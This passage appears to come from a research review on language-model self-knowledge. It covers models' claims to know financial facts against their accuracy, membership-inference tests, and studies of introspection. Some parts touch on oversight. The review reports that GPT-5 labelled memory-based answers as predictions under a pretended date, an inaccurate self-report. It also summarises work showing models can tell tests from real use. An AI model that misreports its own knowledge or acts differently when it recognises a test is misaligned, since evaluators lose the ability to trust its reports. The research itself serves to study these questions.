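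A model can get some facts right without knowing them. Choosing the option closest to last month's value gives the right answer for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues left those facts out when measuring accuracy. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so they averaged accuracy over the three outcomes. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. This left 1,340 controlled facts, on which guessing gives about 27% accuracy.

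| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when claiming to know | Correct when denying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |

The models' claims are somewhat informative, since all five models did better on facts they claimed to know. But no single correction would fix the errors in these claims, because GPT-5 was right about most of the facts it denied knowing, while the small Qwen model claimed to know 69% of the facts and did little better than guessing.

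### How much does GPT-5 understate?

The gap between 76% and 38% overstates the problem somewhat, because the 76% covers the 1,340 controlled facts and the 38% covers all 2,226. The published figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts.

Some of its correct answers must also be lucky guesses. If GPT-5 knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at random, then

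0.76 = k + 0.27 × (1 − k)

which gives k ≈ 0.67. So it would know about two-thirds of the controlled facts and claim to know 45%, which is still a large difference.

This calculation assumes that a model either knows a value or knows nothing about it. GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but correctly chose 55.51. A model with only a vague memory that the price was in the mid-50s could do the same, and its denial would be reasonable. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge was largest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right and claimed to know 5%. For interest-rate decisions, which are easier to remember exactly, accuracy and claims were much closer in all four larger models. Asking for the price without options would show how much of the gap comes from partial memory.

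Partial memory is also a problem when testing a model as a forecaster. Within the period its knowledge covers, GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the controlled facts but got 75% of those right. It denied knowing any of the controlled facts from after that period and got 33% of them right. A test that kept only the facts GPT-5 denies knowing would therefore still include many that it can answer from memory.

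Over the whole set of questions, GPT-5 was 34 percentage points more accurate when it claimed to know the answer than when it said it didn't. The difference fell to 18 points when Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, so the dates in the questions explain part of it. Anyone who knows roughly when GPT-5's training ended could predict that it won't know last month's inflation rate.

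The remaining 18 points could come from an internal signal, or from a general pattern that models recall interest rates better than share prices. Another model might be able to use that pattern too. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could ask GPT-4o to predict which facts GPT-5 can recall, then compare those predictions with GPT-5's own.

### Claims that outlast knowledge

Qian and colleagues also compared the point where a model's knowledge ends with the point where it stops claiming to know. They defined the end of knowledge as the last quarter in which accuracy stayed above the midpoint between guessing and the model's accuracy for 2015 to 2020. For a model that was 67% accurate in those years, the midpoint is 47%. They defined the end of claims as the last quarter in which the model claimed to know at least half as often as in 2015 to 2020.

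| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Published cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | none |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama 3.3 kept answering that it knew financial facts for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to about chance. For GPT-4o, this gap was one quarter. Lower thresholds increased GPT-4o's gap to six quarters, while Llama's stayed at six or seven.

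A third version of the question began with a pretended date, such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023", and asked the model to predict the value for the following month. Qian and colleagues compared this with the same request without a date:

| Model | Claims to know, without and with the date | Correct, without and with the date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% → 1% | 76% → 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% → 4% | 43% → 44% |
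| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% → 0% | 41% → 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% → 46% | 44% → 43% |

GPT-5's denials are defensible as role-play, because nobody in May 2023 could have known June's inflation. But a model that was really answering as if it were May would also have become less accurate. GPT-5 labelled 99% of its answers within its knowledge period as predictions, yet 82% of these were right, compared with 39% after that period. The pretended date changed how GPT-5 labelled its answers, but GPT-5 still answered from memory.

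These results come from older models and cover one narrow kind of fact. Newer models may be better at reporting their own knowledge, though the GPT-5 results show that greater knowledge alone does not make the reports accurate.

### Knowing a fact and having trained on a source

FinDendro counts a model's claim to know as correct if the model can pick the right answer. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) instead holds that a model should answer a question if a document in its training data contains the answer, and otherwise reply "I don't know". By that standard, some of Llama's claims to know about 2022 could be correct even if the model did not retain the figures.

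The two standards usually agree when a model has trained on a fact often enough. *LUMOS* (2026) traced facts from the training data of one open model family to the models' answers. It found that exposure in training is central to reliability, and that neither larger models nor step-by-step reasoning could make up for its absence. But a model's claim to know a fact doesn't identify where it learned the fact. A model can correctly name Jane Austen as the author of *Emma* even if a particular page that mentions this was not in its training data.

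### Asking about a passage

Researchers have mostly tested indirect versions of the question "Did you train on this passage?" *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Familiarity Ranking. It gives a model the title of a paper and three short excerpts: one from the paper, a paraphrase of that excerpt, and one from another paper. It then asks the model to rank them by how likely they are to appear in the named paper. If the model ranks the original first, the paraphrase second and the unrelated excerpt last, the test counts the original as training data.

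Janicki and colleagues used about 100 arXiv papers from late 2020 as members (texts in the training data) and about 100 from November 2024 to April 2025 as non-members. They also compared old and new versions of about 200 Wikipedia articles. They could not check the training data, so they assumed that it included the older texts.

Across six models, the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.57. The best result came from GPT-4o on the arXiv papers. It ranked the excerpts correctly for 45.9% of the older papers and 32.3% of the newer ones. Each paper gets only a yes or a no, so the AUC is

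(1 + 0.459 − 0.323) / 2 = 0.568

A random ordering would be right one time in six (17%). GPT-4o therefore did much better than chance even on papers published a year after its training data ended, probably because it could match an excerpt to a title and tell an original from a paraphrase. When the models instead rated each excerpt from 0 to 10, GPT-4o was right more often for the newer papers (74%) than for the older (68%).

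Three existing methods that use only a model's text output did no better overall. One asks the model to pick out a real passage shown alongside three paraphrases of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked correctly for 92% of the older papers and 82% of the newer ones. Better models get more of these questions right whether or not they trained on the passage, so a correct answer from a better model is weaker evidence that it trained on the passage.

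The largest consistent difference between older and newer papers came from hiding every name in an excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet restored 46% of the names in the older papers and 36% in the newer ones, and all six models did better on the older papers. Janicki and colleagues consider this their strongest evidence of memorisation. But they separated the groups by date, so the models may have done better because the names in older papers are better known.

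The Wikipedia comparison avoids that problem by keeping the subject the same. But much of a 2025 article may be identical to its 2020 version, so many "non-members" contain text that the model trained on. This makes an AUC near 0.5 hard to interpret.

With these prompts, the tester asks about the content of a source and infers membership from the answer, but never asks the model directly about its training. A tester could do so with the coin-flip pairs from the OLMo 2 experiment, by asking the model which document in each pair it was trained on. Token-probability scores without a reference model did little better than guessing on those pairs, so the model would need better information than those scores provide to answer accurately.

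### Recognising a test

Language models can often tell a test of their abilities from ordinary use, but this does not show that they know what is in their training data. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and coding sessions as tests or real use, and the AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Some of the records came from other models, so this result cannot depend on a model remembering its own sessions. Tests share features such as artificial tasks and fixed answer formats, and a model that has trained on many tests can recognise another. It may therefore recognise a new exam question as a test without having trained on it, and fail to recognise a question from its training data that somebody has rewritten as a casual message. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote ordinary requests in the format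 of a benchmark, and a standard probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training the probe on examples in which format and purpose varied separately reduced this to 7.2%. Even the better probe recognises a familiar kind of input, which does not show that the model trained on a particular item or that it can detect unfamiliar input.

### Training a model to report

Early work on self-knowledge tested whether models can judge if they know the answer to a question, which is easier than judging whether a text was in their training data. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research going back to Kadavath and colleagues in 2022 that found models can do this with some accuracy. The model is predicting its own correctness, and that prediction may be right for a fact it worked out for itself and wrong for a text it trained on and forgot.

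Prato and colleagues came closer to asking about training data. They invented diarists, wrote between one and eight diary entries for each, and trained small models on every entry as a separate document. They also trained the models on sample requests to recall all of a diarist's entries in order. They then tested the models on diarists without a sample request, and counted an answer as correct only if it had the right number of entries and every word was right.

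Small models produced a seemingly random number of diary entries. With enough parameters and enough diarists to learn from, models began to produce the right number, and they did no worse on diarists with eight entries than on those with one. So a model's output can depend on how many documents about a subject it trained on.

The model may stop because no further entry is probable, rather than because it contains a count it could report, much as a person can recite a poem to the end without knowing how many lines it has. The models also did much better when all of a diarist's entries were in a single document, which suggests that combining information from separate documents is part of the difficulty. Real training data is far less tidy and comes without practice questions about its contents.

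Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Me, Myself, and π* that a model can sometimes answer questions about its own behaviour without being trained on such questions. They trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with randomly chosen words. This made it better at answering questions like "What will my first word likely be?" The model had learned a link between prompts and words and could use it to answer a new kind of question.

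These results show that self-reports can depend on what a model learned in training, and so do the models that Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained to name the batch an alias came from. But the facts in all three experiments were simple, artificial and recently learned.

### The dispute over introspection

Researchers disagree about whether models can report on their own internal states more generally. Naphade and colleagues argue that they can. Their tests include predicting a particular word in a reply before writing it, predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma, and working out which of five similar questions led to a given reply. The models had to answer without reasoning in writing first, so they could not write out the reply and read the answer from it.

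In the cross-model comparison, models on average predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, by a margin that would arise by chance about 2% of the time. This result favours some form of self-knowledge. However, the definition in *Looking Inward* requires the other models to be trained on the first model's behaviour, and these were not. *Looking Inward* did train the second model this way and still found that models predicted themselves better, but only after they were trained to do so and only on simple tasks. They struggled with longer outputs such as stories.

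In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that much of the evidence for introspection has simpler explanations. In one earlier experiment, researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, gave the model labelled examples, and asked it to label more. The model did better than chance, apparently by reading its own activations. But Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input words alone, and it did as well or better. When they used groups unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model was barely more accurate than if it had always chosen the more common label.

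They also re-examined an experiment in which Lindsey added the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected "thought". This avoids the earlier problem because the words in the prompt stay the same. Lindsey's result held in two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which often reported an injection when there was one and rarely when there wasn't.

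Singh and colleagues then added a condition with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Both models often reported an injected thought here too. When the options also included manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be detecting that something is unusual, without specifically detecting a change to their activations. They conclude that success in the original experiment does not establish introspection, but not that models are incapable of it.

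The experiments don't test OOD detection, although sensitivity to something unusual may sound like it. The unusual element was an odd instruction or an artificial change to the activations, and nobody compared either with the training data.

Researchers disagree partly because they define introspection differently. Singh and colleagues require a model to represent its internal states as internal states, not only to use them to produce a correct report. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) set a weaker standard. They do not count a model's account of how it wrote a piece of fiction or poetry as introspection, but they do count a case in which a model correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. The weaker standard is enough for judging whether a text was in the training data,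 because a report that reliably depended on a trace of training would be useful evidence even if it did not count as introspection.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's reports with the information inside it. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, changed the activations for one, and asked the model which one it was. They also tested whether a linear probe could identify the same sentence from the activations.

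| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The information was easy to read from the activations long before the model could report it. The probe reached 37% accuracy before any training, so the network's structure alone preserves some of the signal. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that locating the changed sentence need not mean that a model has broad access to its own workings. The model's accuracy also fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when they made the change a few layers later.

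The change they made was about four times the size of a typical activation. Training once on a document left a much fainter trace in OLMo 2, and membership probes have barely beaten guessing on fair comparisons. Even a model that could report every strong signal in its activations might therefore report almost nothing about whether it was trained on a particular page.
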